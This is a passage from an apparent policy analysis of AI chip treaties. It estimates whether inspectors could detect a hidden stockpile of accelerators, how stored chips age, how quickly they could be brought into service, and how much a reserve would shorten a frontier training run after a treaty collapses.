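A large store of unused chips has already become public. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China, where Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has the same processing power as an H100 and more memory, so this store exceeds the middle case of 500,000 H100-equivalents. It is weak evidence that inspectors would find a covert stockpile, because the owners were waiting for import permission and had no treaty inspectors to hide the chips from.

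### Signs during activation

Once a state started putting its reserve to work, inspectors would have much more to observe.

| Stage | Signs that inspectors might notice |
|---|---|
| Storage | Missing chips in the accounts; a report from someone who knows |
| Preparing a site | Construction, new power lines, purchases of transformers and cooling equipment |
| Installing the chips | Deliveries to the site; engineers leaving other projects |
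| Switching on | Higher electricity use and waste heat; replies to location checks from any connected chips |
| Training | High power use that continues for weeks; heavy data traffic if several sites work together |
| After release of the model | Traces in the model of the hardware that trained it |

A state that prepared the site years before it needed the chips could activate them sooner, but satellites could photograph the building and its power supply while the treaty was still in force. Inspectors might ask why a site had a 100-megawatt power connection and nothing to use it. The state could reply that it was building a factory or an ordinary data centre, which might have been true when construction began.

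A technique reported in November 2026 can find traces of the training chips in a finished model. Before training, developers fill a model with random numbers, and the pattern depends partly on how many processing units each chip has. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* reports that a group called UnemploymentLabs reproduced the process on Nvidia chips and matched the patterns to several Chinese models. The group could tell which family of chips the developers had used and roughly how many, but not where the chips were. The technique works only on models whose weights (the numbers learned in training) are public, and a state that had just broken a treaty would have little reason to publish them. Even if it did, training would already be over. The earlier signs are more useful, if they appear within the response window.

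### How accurate could the accounts be?

Inspectors could probably account for chips made after a treaty begins by checking one company's records against another's. One company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes all the lithography machines that print the most advanced logic chips, and different companies make most of the memory. If each accelerator needed six stacks of memory, and memory makers had sold 60 million stacks for accelerators, there should be 10 million accelerators. A packaging plant that reported only 9.9 million would have to explain the other 600,000 stacks. A state that wanted to hide new chips would need false records from several companies, some of them outside its control. The error in a count of new chips could therefore be far below 1%.

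Chips sold before the treaty are much harder to account for. Companies kept records of them for business purposes, and Feldgoise notes that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before reaching the user. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes the traditional method, in which employees watch a production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate. This is expensive, and it can't be done for chips already sold. The top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is 1.3 million H100-equivalents above the bottom, so the uncertainty about smuggling alone is larger than most plausible reserves.

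False scrap reports could also hide working chips. If 3% of a fleet of 10 million failed each year (another illustrative rate), its owners would report 300,000 dead chips annually, and if a third of those reports were false, they would hide 100,000 working chips. A treaty could largely solve this by requiring owners to hand over every dead chip, but that would not help with chips discarded before it took effect. A company that says it threw away 20,000 processors before the treaty may be telling the truth but have no way to prove it.

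A state can show inspectors the chips it has but can't easily prove that it has no others, which Harack and colleagues list among the main challenges of verification. Even an honest state would probably have some unexplained discrepancy in its accounts. If the treaty treated every discrepancy as a violation, honest states would be accused of cheating, but if it tolerated discrepancies of up to 1%, a state could hide that many chips without formally being in breach.

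Whether inspectors would notice a hidden reserve depends heavily on how many chips exist when the treaty begins. At the end of 2025 China had about 2 million H100-equivalents, so a 5% accounting error would have been only 100,000. If the treaty began in 2029, when China might have 18 million, the same error would be 900,000, more than the middle case. Inspectors would have to cut the error to about 0.5% to notice a missing 100,000. They would probably notice a reserve of 1.5 million in either year, but they could not rule out the low case in 2029 without much better records than the chip industry has now.

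## How quickly could stored chips be put to work?

If a hidden chip stockpile escapes inspection, its value years later depends on how the chips have aged and how long they take to activate. Some may have failed, and most will probably be older than the chips rivals are using. None can train a model until engineers have built them into a working computer.

### What storage does to a chip

Chips wear out through use, may deteriorate in storage, and become obsolete when better ones appear. Stored chips avoid wear from use, the kind of ageing operators have measured best.

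Large clusters break down often. While Meta was training Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every 30 minutes. But an interruption doesn't always mean a dead chip, since software faults also stop a run and a restart often brings the chip back. The 419 interruptions equal about 17 a year for every 100 chips, whereas an AFP report on SpaceDaily gives an annual failure rate of 9% from a Meta study of Llama. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports a higher figure from IBM, 2–5% a month for hardware failures, many of which the manufacturer had to repair. That figure probably covers whole servers, which contain many parts besides accelerators.

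Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, has one of the longest records of processor failures. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 of its processors over almost seven years. The first failure was an uncorrectable memory error for 3,093 of them and a lost connection to the server for another 1,127. The other 78% had neither failure before they left service or the record ended. Temperature made a large difference. The software engineer Sean Goedecke writes in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that more than 95% of the processors in the coolest part of each cabinet survived three years. Six-year survival there ranged from just over 60% to over 90%, depending on the processor's position.

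The common claim that AI chips last three years at most comes from an unnamed Google architect, whose remarks Shilov reported in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*. Goedecke traces the remarks to what looks like a paid interview and doubts them. Even the architect thought that running chips less would prolong their lives. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, an Nvidia model from 2018, for a year. Such chips have typically already spent about three years in a data centre. The team removed weak units beforehand with stress tests and provided 10% extra chips to cover failures.

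A covert training project that started with 100,000 chips and could get no more would have about 62,000 left after five years and 39,000 after ten if 9% failed permanently each year. An idle reserve would probably last longer, but how much longer is uncertain because the evidence on storage is scarce and mostly concerns simpler parts.

In *Long Term Storage Evaluation of Semiconductor Devices*, a 2021 paper from the chipmaker Texas Instruments, Smith, Lange and colleagues examined parts from 56 batches stored for 10 to 21 years below 30°C and 80% relative humidity. They soldered five to ten units from each batch, and none failed. They found no sign that storage had made the parts less reliable and concluded that well-stored parts keep for well over 15 years. An earlier Texas Instruments study also supported storage for more than ten years, after examining 11 devices that had spent two to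 ten years in a warehouse. Those devices connect through a grid of solder balls, as large processors do.

The parts in the 2021 study were mostly amplifiers, voltage regulators and simple logic chips, nearly all with fewer than 100 connections. An accelerator has thousands, and its package combines large logic dies with stacks of memory. Texas Instruments also has a commercial interest in customers accepting old stock. DfR Solutions' *Solderability after Long Term Storage* says the main problem in long-term storage is that parts stop taking solder properly. It also lists tin whiskers, thin filaments that can cause short circuits, and voids in the metal. Finished accelerators are already soldered to their boards, so poor solderability would mainly affect a state that had stored loose components to assemble later.

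No comparable study of accelerators or complete AI servers seems to exist. The MIRI team member who guessed how many chips would escape inspection knows of no good estimate of how long chips last, even in use. Any storage loss rate is therefore an assumption. A reserve of 100,000 chips would have about 90,000 working after ten years at a loss rate of 1% a year, and about 60,000 at 5%.

New hardware also tends to fail more often early in its life, so a reserve that had never run would have these failures during the breakout. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a platform that trained models on between 1,688 and 2,144 early-life accelerators from March to August 2025. Its operators tested servers before giving them work, to isolate the faulty ones. A state could do much of this testing before it stored the chips. Testing a reserve of 100,000 chips for a day each, 1,000 at a time, would take 100 days and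 need about 1.5 megawatts, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary factory's power use. These tests would find bad chips but would not show whether all 100,000 worked together.

### Obsolescence under a treaty

While companies are racing, chips become obsolete long before most of them wear out. Epoch AI measured how long after its release each chip design was last used to train one of the ten largest models of its time. For five designs at least as recent as the V100, the median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. Resale prices fall too. Cao and colleagues report that a V100 cost $10,000 at launch and about $60 second-hand in March 2026.

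Electricity is a large part of the reason old chips can become uneconomical while they still work. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains that an operator with a limited power supply earns more by using it for newer chips. A government in a breakout would worry less about earnings, but if it had little power available, it would still get more computing from newer chips.

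Chips could become obsolete much more slowly under a treaty. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers, includes a draft treaty whose explanatory notes describe chip sales as a fairly short-term risk, because AI chips typically last only a few years. This is reasonable for chips that run every day and compete with new designs, but less so for chips in a warehouse, especially if the treaty has stopped chip designs from improving.

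Another option in the notes is to ban all production of new AI chips if monitoring the factories proved infeasible. A hidden reserve would then grow as a share of the world's compute, because declared chips in use would wear out faster than stored ones. If 9% of working chips and 1% of stored chips failed each year and were not replaced, the world's 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would fall to about 8.6 million in ten years, while a reserve of 100,000 would fall to about 90,000. The reserve's share would roughly double, from 0.5% to 1%.

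Under Plan A, the reserve's share of the world's compute would shrink instead. Assuming the total doubles every two years from the start of 2029, a reserve of 500,000 H100-equivalents would fall from 0.25% of it to 0.03% by 2035.

Better algorithms would increase what the stored chips could do under either kind of treaty. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a third each year, which is also an assumption, 100,000 chips could do after ten years what would have taken about 5.8 million at the start. A rival that knew the same algorithms would get the same improvement from its declared chips, so the improvement would give the reserve's owner no relative advantage. Some of the improvement might also depend on newer hardware. Cao and colleagues had to write their own software to run a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on V100s, which have little memory, and spread the model over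 as many as 80 chips.

### From crates to a cluster

To put stored chips to work, a state needs a building with power and cooling, and servers to hold the chips. It also needs a network fast enough for thousands of servers to work on one task, software to run the servers, and engineers who can find and fix faults.

The Colossus cluster in Memphis shows how quickly a company can put chips to work. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Nvidia built the facility and a system of 100,000 H100-generation chips in 122 days, according to NVIDIA (2024). Training began 19 days after the first rack of servers arrived. These figures come from a press release by the company that sold the chips, and training may have begun before all 100,000 were working. Musk had first heard that building a data centre would take 18 to 24 months, according to *Colossus (supercomputer)*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. He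 looked for an empty building instead and found a former Electrolux factory. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* reports that xAI doubled the system to about 200,000 chips in roughly 92 more days.

More ordinary projects take longer. Meta needed a year and a half for two research clusters with 24,000 A100s in total, according to *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024). The paper presents this as fast and attributes the speed to mature equipment that did not need extensive custom data-centre designs.

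| Project | What the time covers | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus, first 100,000 chips | Building the facility and the system | 122 days |
| Colossus, first 100,000 chips | First rack on site to start of training | 19 days |
| Colossus, next 100,000 chips | Expansion | About 92 days |
| Meta's research clusters, 24,000 chips | Bringing the clusters into use | 1.5 years |
| Estimate first given to Musk | Building a data centre | 18–24 months |

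A state that started with loose accelerators would also have to build servers. Each server needs a board to hold the accelerators, ordinary processors, memory, power supplies and network cards. Rebuilding the V100 cluster that Cao and colleagues built would cost $22,000 in March 2026, and the accelerators account for only $7,680 of that. Newer accelerators would make up a much larger share of the cost, but the state would still need the other parts before it could use them.

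The network can also slow the cluster. Nvidia claims that its networking equipment kept data throughput on Colossus at 95% of the maximum, and that standard Ethernet would reach only 60% at that scale. The comparison probably favors Nvidia's own product, but a state that connected its chips badly would still leave many of them waiting for data.

A few faults can stop a large training run because the chips have to work in step. If one server in a thousand were faulty, a job on 100 servers would have about a 10% chance of including a bad one. A job on 12,500 servers, enough for 100,000 chips, would almost certainly include several. Kokolis and colleagues therefore check the health of every server in Meta's clusters every five minutes and remove those that fail. The state would also need spare chips. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues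 (2025) studied 1,168 Nvidia processors at the University of Illinois over two and a half years. They found that a typical server was available 99.5% of the time and projected that larger systems would need 5% to 20% extra capacity to cover failures. A reserve of 100,000 chips would then provide about 83,000 to 95,000 for training.

Software and staff are harder to store than hardware. Meta spent 56% of the training time for OPT-175B dealing with failures, according to a review that *ReviveMoE* cites. Running large clusters teaches engineers to avoid such delays. Under Plan A, legal training runs would keep many people in practice, and a government could move them to the hidden chips. Under the MIRI draft, few people would have worked on a large training run recently, and after a decade some of the best engineers might have left the field.

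### How much power the chips need

An H100 uses up to 700 watts, but the site also has to power the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reports that Colossus was running about 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 newer GB200s on roughly 300 megawatts in September 2025, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. *Colossus 1 & 2*, from the lesser-known source gentic.news, gives 150 megawatts for the initial site, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Together these figures suggest that a reserve of H100s would need about 1.3 to 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

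| Reserve (H100s) | Chips alone | Whole site, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 130–150 MW |
| 500,000 | 350 MW | 650–750 MW |
| 1.5 million | 1,050 MW | 1,950–2,250 MW |

Older chips need more power than newer ones for the same computing. An A100 uses about 400 watts and counts as roughly 0.3 H100-equivalents, so matching 100,000 H100s would take about 333,000 A100s, which would use about 133 megawatts, nearly twice as much as the H100s. Goedecke cites a claim that Nvidia's newer B100 draws twice as much power as an A100 but does five times the work.

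A state could connect the site to the grid or bring in generators. xAI did both for its Colossus supercomputer. According to gentic.news, it had a 150-megawatt substation in 97 days and brought in 420 megawatts of gas turbines, which initially lacked permits. Lockwood, an engineer who keeps notes on supercomputers, identifies a nearby 1.1-gigawatt gas power station as almost the only source of Colossus's electricity. A site for 500,000 H100s would need 60% to 70% of that station's output.

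A government could get power faster than a company by overriding permit requirements or taking power from other users. For example, it might close an aluminium smelter and install the chips there, using its large grid connection. It would still need the right transformers and enough cooling, and shortages of either could take months to resolve. Splitting 500,000 chips among five sites would make each connection easier to find, but the state would need five construction crews to build them all at once. If one crew built the sites in sequence at the pace of Colossus, the work would take about 16 months.

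### Why chips may not be the slowest step

Many of these steps can happen at the same time. Engineers can assemble servers while builders install the cooling, for instance, but they can't install the servers until both are ready. The critical path is the chain of steps that determines the finishing date. A hidden reserve saves time only if obtaining chips would otherwise be on that path.

Let *S* be the time until the site has power and cooling, *H* the time until the chips are in working servers, and *N* the time until the network equipment arrives. Let *I* be the time for installation and *F* the time for fault testing. If the state works on the site, servers and network equipment in parallel, the activation time is

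*T* = max(*S*, *H*, *N*) + *I* + *F*

A reserve of complete servers reduces *H* to almost zero. But if the site takes longer to prepare than buying new servers would have, *S* determines the result and the reserve saves no time.

The table below assumes that after a treaty collapses, a state without a reserve needs 12 months to obtain new servers. It also assumes that network equipment takes four months to obtain, unless the state has stored it, and that installation and testing take two months. These numbers are illustrative, and a state could shorten the 12 months by seizing declared chips.

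| Situation when the treaty ends | Activation without a reserve | Activation with stored servers | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site needs 18 months | 20 months | 20 months | None |
| Site needs 4 months | 14 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| Site ready, network equipment not stored | 14 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| Site ready, network equipment stored | 14 months | 2 months | 12 months |

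Preparing the site in advance doesn't help the state unless it also stores the network equipment. If its chips were loose and assembling the servers took six months, activation would take eight months in each of the last three cases.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that he had chips in inventory that he could not plug in, according to TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory*. He said the problem was power and the construction of "warm shells", meaning empty data-centre buildings ready for hardware, not the supply of chips. If a treaty ended under those conditions, a warehouse of extra chips would give its owner little advantage until it had somewhere to put them. The advantage could be larger after a long treaty, particularly if chip factories had closed and data centres had lost their hardware.

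### Four levels of readiness

A state can put stored chips to work sooner by doing more of the preparation while the treaty is still in force, but each step costs money and gives inspectors more to notice. The times below are rough estimates for 100,000 H100-equivalents, based on the documented builds and assuming that server assembly takes six months.

| What the state has prepared | Work left after the decision | Activation time | Extra cost and exposure |
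|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators alone | Servers, network, site, testing | 8–24 months | Storage and a few guards |
| Accelerators in servers | Network, site, testing | 4–24 months | Server parts, more storage space, more suppliers |
| Servers, network equipment and a prepared site | Installation, testing | 1–3 months | A large unused building with a power supply |
| Servers to move into declared data centres | Transport, installation, testing | 1–3 months if there is spare power | Little extra cost, but the rival knows the locations |

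Storing accelerators alone is the cheapest and least conspicuous option. It suits a state that wants insurance against a slow collapse of the treaty, since it could order servers and prepare a site as relations worsened. Mounting the accelerators in servers before storing them would save time only if the site would otherwise be ready before the servers, but it would also let the state test the complete machines.

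The prepared site cuts activation time to weeks or a few months, but is expensive. At the $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues assume, 100,000 chips cost $3 billion. Goedecke estimates that land, power, cooling and similar items account for 30–50% of data-centre spending. On that basis the site would cost at least another $1.3 billion to $3 billion, and counting the other server components would raise the estimate. The state would also have to maintain the building, perhaps for decades, and replace ageing equipment.

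A state might avoid part of this cost by running the site as an ordinary data centre, which has a legitimate reason to have power and cooling and would keep its operators in practice. But if the declared chips used all the power, the state would have to switch them off to run the hidden ones. That would add no computing power if the hidden chips were the same type, and would lose some if they were older. So the site would have to keep a large part of its power supply unused, and inspectors could see that from the electricity records.

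If the treaty collapsed, stored chips could also go into declared data centres, but spare power would limit how many each site could take. A site with 20 megawatts to spare could run about 14,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, so a reserve of 100,000 would need seven such sites. Even with a working site and an experienced crew, xAI took about three months to add the second 100,000 chips at Colossus.

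A treaty that moved declared chips to other sites would make it much easier to put stored chips to work. The MIRI draft would concentrate chips in monitored facilities, and some of the data centres they came from might still have their power and cooling. A state could put its hidden servers into those empty buildings without spending anything on a secret site. But its rival would know from before the treaty where the buildings were, and could watch them for deliveries.

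## How much sooner could a frontier training run finish?

Once installed, a stored chip speeds up a training run as much as any other chip of its type. The time a hidden reserve saves therefore depends on how many other chips the state can use. If the state still has 10 million declared chips after the treaty ends, adding 500,000 from the reserve shortens a very large run by less than two days. If it has lost the declared chips, the same 500,000 could save about four months.

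The run times below are illustrative calculations based on assumed inputs, not forecasts. The published figures help only in judging whether those inputs are reasonable.

### Calculating the length of a run

The length of a training run follows from its size and the speed of the chips:

run time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) compared the computing power of Microsoft's data centre in Atlanta with what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and found that the site could complete 23 runs of that size every month. The original run took 90 to 100 days.

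The calculations here assume that each H100-equivalent does 3.5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That is about 35% of an H100's peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ at the 16-bit precision common in training. This utilisation is lower than the 50% assumed earlier for a group of 16 chips because large clusters lose more time to communication and faults.

Published estimates fall on both sides of this 35% figure. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for the main stage of training, but that range is for H800s, which have slower connections than H100s. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 246 million H100-hours, which works out to 5.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second for each chip, or 57% of the peak. That is weak evidence for a higher figure, because Epoch AI inferred both numbers largely from xAI's public statements,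 which it says are often vague.

A reserve of older chips with little memory could fall short of 3.5 × 10¹⁴ per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy for real performance.

The examples use two run sizes, 5 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ FLOP. The smaller is the estimate for Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run. Later models may have used more, but developers rarely publish the figure. The larger is an assumed size for a later frontier run. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would come a little under two years after Grok 4, around the middle of 2027. A treaty could stop this growth, so the larger run may be more than a state needs to overtake its rivals.

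The work is easiest to measure in chip-months, where one chip-month is one H100-equivalent running for one month. At the assumed speed, a chip-month is about 9.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The Grok 4-sized run then takes about 543,000 chip-months, and the 10²⁸ FLOP run takes about 10.9 million.

The reserve in the main examples is 500,000 working H100-equivalents. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's total for all its research and products at about 386,000 at the end of 2024 and about 1.7 million a year later. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading developers in the comparison, had 615,000 at the end of 2025. The reserve would have made its owner a major developer in 2024, but smaller than any of the five by the end of 2025.

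### If the declared chips stay usable

Suppose the treaty collapses and the state keeps control of 10 million declared chips, all in working data centres. Together they do 3.5 × 10²¹ operations a second and finish the run of 10²⁸ FLOP in about 33.1 days. Adding the 500,000 hidden chips reduces this to about 31.5 days. The Grok 4-sized run takes less than two days either way, and the hidden chips shorten it by about two hours.

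The reserve shortens the run by a fraction equal to its share of all the chips used, here 500,000 out of 10.5 million, or just under 5%. A reserve three times as large would save only about four days on the larger run.

Ten million chips is five times what China had at the end of 2025. The five leading developers together were using about 6 million then, by Epoch AI's median estimates, and no developer has put ten million on one run. The state's data centres might be too far apart, or too poorly connected, to train one model together. If only a third of the declared chips could join the run, it would take 99 days without the reserve and 86 with it. This assumes the hidden chips could connect to the others, but a reserve in a remote warehouse might be harder to connect than the data centres left out of the run.

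Even one and a half days overstates the time some states would save, because that figure comes from comparing a state with 500,000 extra chips to one without them. A state that hid chips it already owned could have declared them instead and still had 10.5 million usable chips after the collapse. Hiding them would have saved it no time and lost it years of legal use. Hiding chips helps only if the treaty or a rival would otherwise have taken them away, or if the state could not have declared them without admitting how it got them.

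With this many usable chips, the state could break out quickly without a reserve. Scher and colleagues concede that letting chips exist may leave others too little time to intervene, though they expect strong verification and political will to be enough to stop a state that tried. Under Plan A, both the declared fleet and the stock of unused algorithms keep growing. Forethought notes that companies could keep researching algorithms if they published them, while a joint body decided which were too dangerous to use. A state that left the deal could use the banned algorithms almost immediately. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability to a tenth, a training run that would have taken 33 days would take just over three, and the reserve would save a few hours.

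### If the state loses its declared chips

If the declared chips were moved abroad under the treaty or destroyed by a rival, the state has only its hidden reserve and any new chips it can get.

If 100,000 new chips arrive each month at a steady rate and join the run immediately, the run has 100,000*t* of them after *t* months and has averaged half that many. The new chips have therefore done 50,000*t*² chip-months of work. The Grok 4-sized run needs 543,000 chip-months and takes about 3.3 months. The larger run needs 10.9 million and takes about 14.7 months.

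A reserve that is ready on the first day adds 500,000 chip-months every month. The smaller run then finishes after about one month, in which the reserve does roughly nine-tenths of the work. The larger run takes about 10.6 months, and by then the reserve and the new chips have each done about half of it. In general, with a reserve of *R* chips, *p* new chips a month and *W* chip-months of work,

*Rt* + ½*pt*² = *W*, so *t* = (√(*R*² + 2*pW*) − *R*) ÷ *p*

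As the run gets larger, the time saved approaches but never reaches *R* ÷ *p*, the time the factories would need to make as many chips as the reserve contains. That limit is five months here. The reserve saves 2.3 months on the smaller run and about four on the larger.

Whether 100,000 new chips a month is realistic depends on the state. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100-equivalents, nearly a million a month, and Huawei's at 132,000, or 44,000 a month. A Chinese government cut off from foreign suppliers might have started with less than half the assumed supply, while an American one with access to TSMC's factories could have had ten times the assumed supply. These figures date quickly because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according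 to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the quarter before.

Developers can probably add chips to a run that has already started, which Epoch AI believes is possible "with engineering effort". The assumption that new chips join immediately is less realistic. To estimate OpenAI's fleet, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes chips come into service between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia records their sale, with a median of about one quarter. If new chips took three months to come into service but the reserve was ready at once, the reserve would save about five months on either run. The smaller run would take 1.1 months instead of 6.3, because the reserve would finish it before any new chips were working.

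The 14.7-month run may also be longer than a sensible developer would choose. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are usually a mistake, because a developer who waited could start with better algorithms and cheaper chips. Its range for the longest worthwhile run is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch AI assumes that hardware and algorithms keep improving at historical rates. After a treaty that had stopped research for a decade, progress might restart slowly, and the state would then gain less by waiting. If progress restarted quickly, the state would do better to train a smaller model first.

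With a fixed deadline, the state could use the reserve to train a larger model instead of finishing sooner. In three months, the new chips alone could complete a run of about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly smaller than Grok 4's. Adding the reserve would allow 1.8 × 10²⁷, more than four times as much. After 8.6 months, Epoch AI's median for the longest worthwhile run, the totals would be 3.4 × 10²⁷ without the reserve and 7.4 × 10²⁷ with it, only about twice as much. The relative advantage is largest in the first months, before the new chips outnumber those in the reserve.

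### If the reserve is not ready

If the stored chips take four months to activate and the new chips already have sites with power, the reserve contributes nothing for the first four months. After that, its contribution by month *t* is 500,000 × (*t* − 4) chip-months. The smaller run finishes on new chips alone after 3.3 months, so the reserve saves no time. Its owner would have done better to put the effort into installing the new chips.

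With activation delayed, the larger run takes about 11.8 months instead of 10.6. The delay loses 2 million chip-months of work, but the cluster has about 1.7 million chips by the end and makes up the loss in less than six weeks. The reserve still saves almost three months. The delay therefore matters much more for a small, quick run than for a large one.

New chips could face the same delay if the state has no spare sites. If no chips could run for the first four months, 400,000 new ones would be ready when the sites opened. The reserve would then shorten the smaller run from 5.2 months to 4.6, and the larger run from 15.3 months to 12.3.

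### Changing the assumptions

Each row in the table below changes one assumption in the example where the state loses its declared chips. The example assumes a reserve of 500,000 chips ready on the first day, 100,000 new chips a month that start work on arrival, and 3.5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip. The results are in months.

| Assumption changed | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, no reserve | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with reserve | 10²⁸ FLOP, no reserve | 10²⁸ FLOP, with reserve |
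|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 1.0 | 14.7 | 10.6 |
| Reserve of 100,000 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 14.7 | 13.8 |
| Reserve of 1.5 million | 3.3 | 0.4 | 14.7 | 6.0 |
| 44,000 new chips a month | 5.0 | 1.0 | 22.2 | 13.6 |
| 1 million new chips a month | 1.0 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| No new chips | Never | 1.1 | Never | 21.7 |
| New chips need 3 months to start | 6.3 | 1.1 | 17.7 | 12.6 |
| Reserve needs 2 months to start | 3.3 | 2.5 | 14.7 | 11.2 |
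| Reserve needs 4 months to start | 3.3 | 3.3 | 14.7 | 11.8 |
| Reserve needs 12 months to start | 3.3 | 3.3 | 14.7 | 14.0 |
| 1 million declared chips stay usable | 0.5 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| 10 million declared chips stay usable | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The time a hidden reserve saves depends mainly on how many declared chips stay usable. If 10 million do, a reserve of 500,000 saves less than two days on either run. Even 1 million usable declared chips would cut the saving on the larger run from about four months to less than two months. A rival deciding how much to worry about a hidden reserve should therefore look first at how many declared chips the state could keep running.

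If the declared chips are gone, the time a hidden reserve saves depends on how fast the state can get new chips. At a million a month, about Nvidia's rate at the end of 2025, a reserve of 500,000 equals two weeks of production and saves about two weeks on the larger run. At Huawei's rate, it saves more than eight months. A hidden reserve is therefore more useful to a state with limited chip production, although such a state would also find it harder to collect one.

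A hidden reserve is most valuable if nobody can make new chips, because a state without one would have to rebuild the supply chain before it could start training. Scher and colleagues think that if governments decommissioned the existing chips and the factories behind them, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence. A state with 500,000 hidden chips could complete a Grok 4-sized run in 33 days and a run of 10²⁸ FLOP in less than two years. A treaty requiring this decommissioning would still be no worse at preventing a breakout than one that let states keep declared chips, since a state with 500,000 hidden chips would be far slower than one with 10 million declared ones.

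The time saved grows more slowly than the reserve. Tripling the reserve from 500,000 to 1.5 million chips roughly doubles the time saved on the larger run, from about four months to just under nine. On the smaller run, the first 500,000 chips save 2.3 months and the next million save only another 0.6, because there is little time left to save.

Uncertainty about utilisation, and so about the useful speed of each chip, matters much more for how soon a breakout could end than for how much time a reserve would save. At 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, near the bottom of Denain and Wu's range, the larger run would take 22.5 months without the reserve and 18.1 with it. At 5.6 × 10¹⁴, the speed implied by the Grok 4 estimates, it would take 11.7 months without the reserve and 7.7 with it. The reserve saves between 4 and 4.5 months in both cases.

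### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers one uninterrupted run of a known size, but a state would also need its chips for other work. Before a large run, developers test their methods in many smaller ones, a step that Sholto Douglas of Anthropic called essential, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* After the main stage comes post-training, which often involves rewarding the model for good answers. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach at most about 20% of their peak speed in that kind of training. A run that goes wrong may have to restart from an earlier saved copy or from the beginning. The finished model also needs chips to run on, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute for this in 2025.

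Of these, experiments could add the most. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on computing for research and development with the cost of the final training runs for their released models. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. Developers pay for chips by the hour, so these percentages are a rough guide to the final runs' share of chip time.

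At OpenAI's ratio, a project that ended in a Grok 4-sized run would need about 5.7 million chip-months, including experiments, instead of 543,000. If the state had lost its declared chips and had to do all that work after the collapse, it would need nearly eleven months without the reserve and nearly seven with it. The reserve would save 3.9 months instead of 2.3. Counting the experiments makes a breakout slower, but it also makes a ready reserve more useful as long as the state has no other chips.

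A state that copied known methods could skip many of the experiments. For this reason, Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's share fits that expectation, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. The size of the final run is also an incomplete measure of the effort needed to develop a model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, but probably more to develop once experiments are counted.

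The kind of treaty also affects how much work would be left. Under Plan A, companies could run many of the experiments legally on declared chips, and a state that left the deal would already know which methods worked. The MIRI draft restricts research on new training methods as well as the size of runs, so a state that complied would have to begin its experiments after the treaty collapsed. A state that ignored the restrictions could do small experiments on a few of its hidden chips, but it would then have to hide chips that are running and the researchers using them.

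## Would a rival have time to respond?

A state gains an advantage from a breakout only if it finishes before its rival can respond. Suppose a state needs four months to activate its hidden chips and train a model. If the rival notices after one month and restarts its own programme a month later, the state has ended the treaty for little gain. If the rival notices after five months, the model has already been trained.

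The rival could respond by resuming its own AI development or by trying to stop the other side's project with sanctions, sabotage or military strikes. Resuming development is easier to analyse because it does not require the rival to know where the hidden chips are.

### A model of a paused leader

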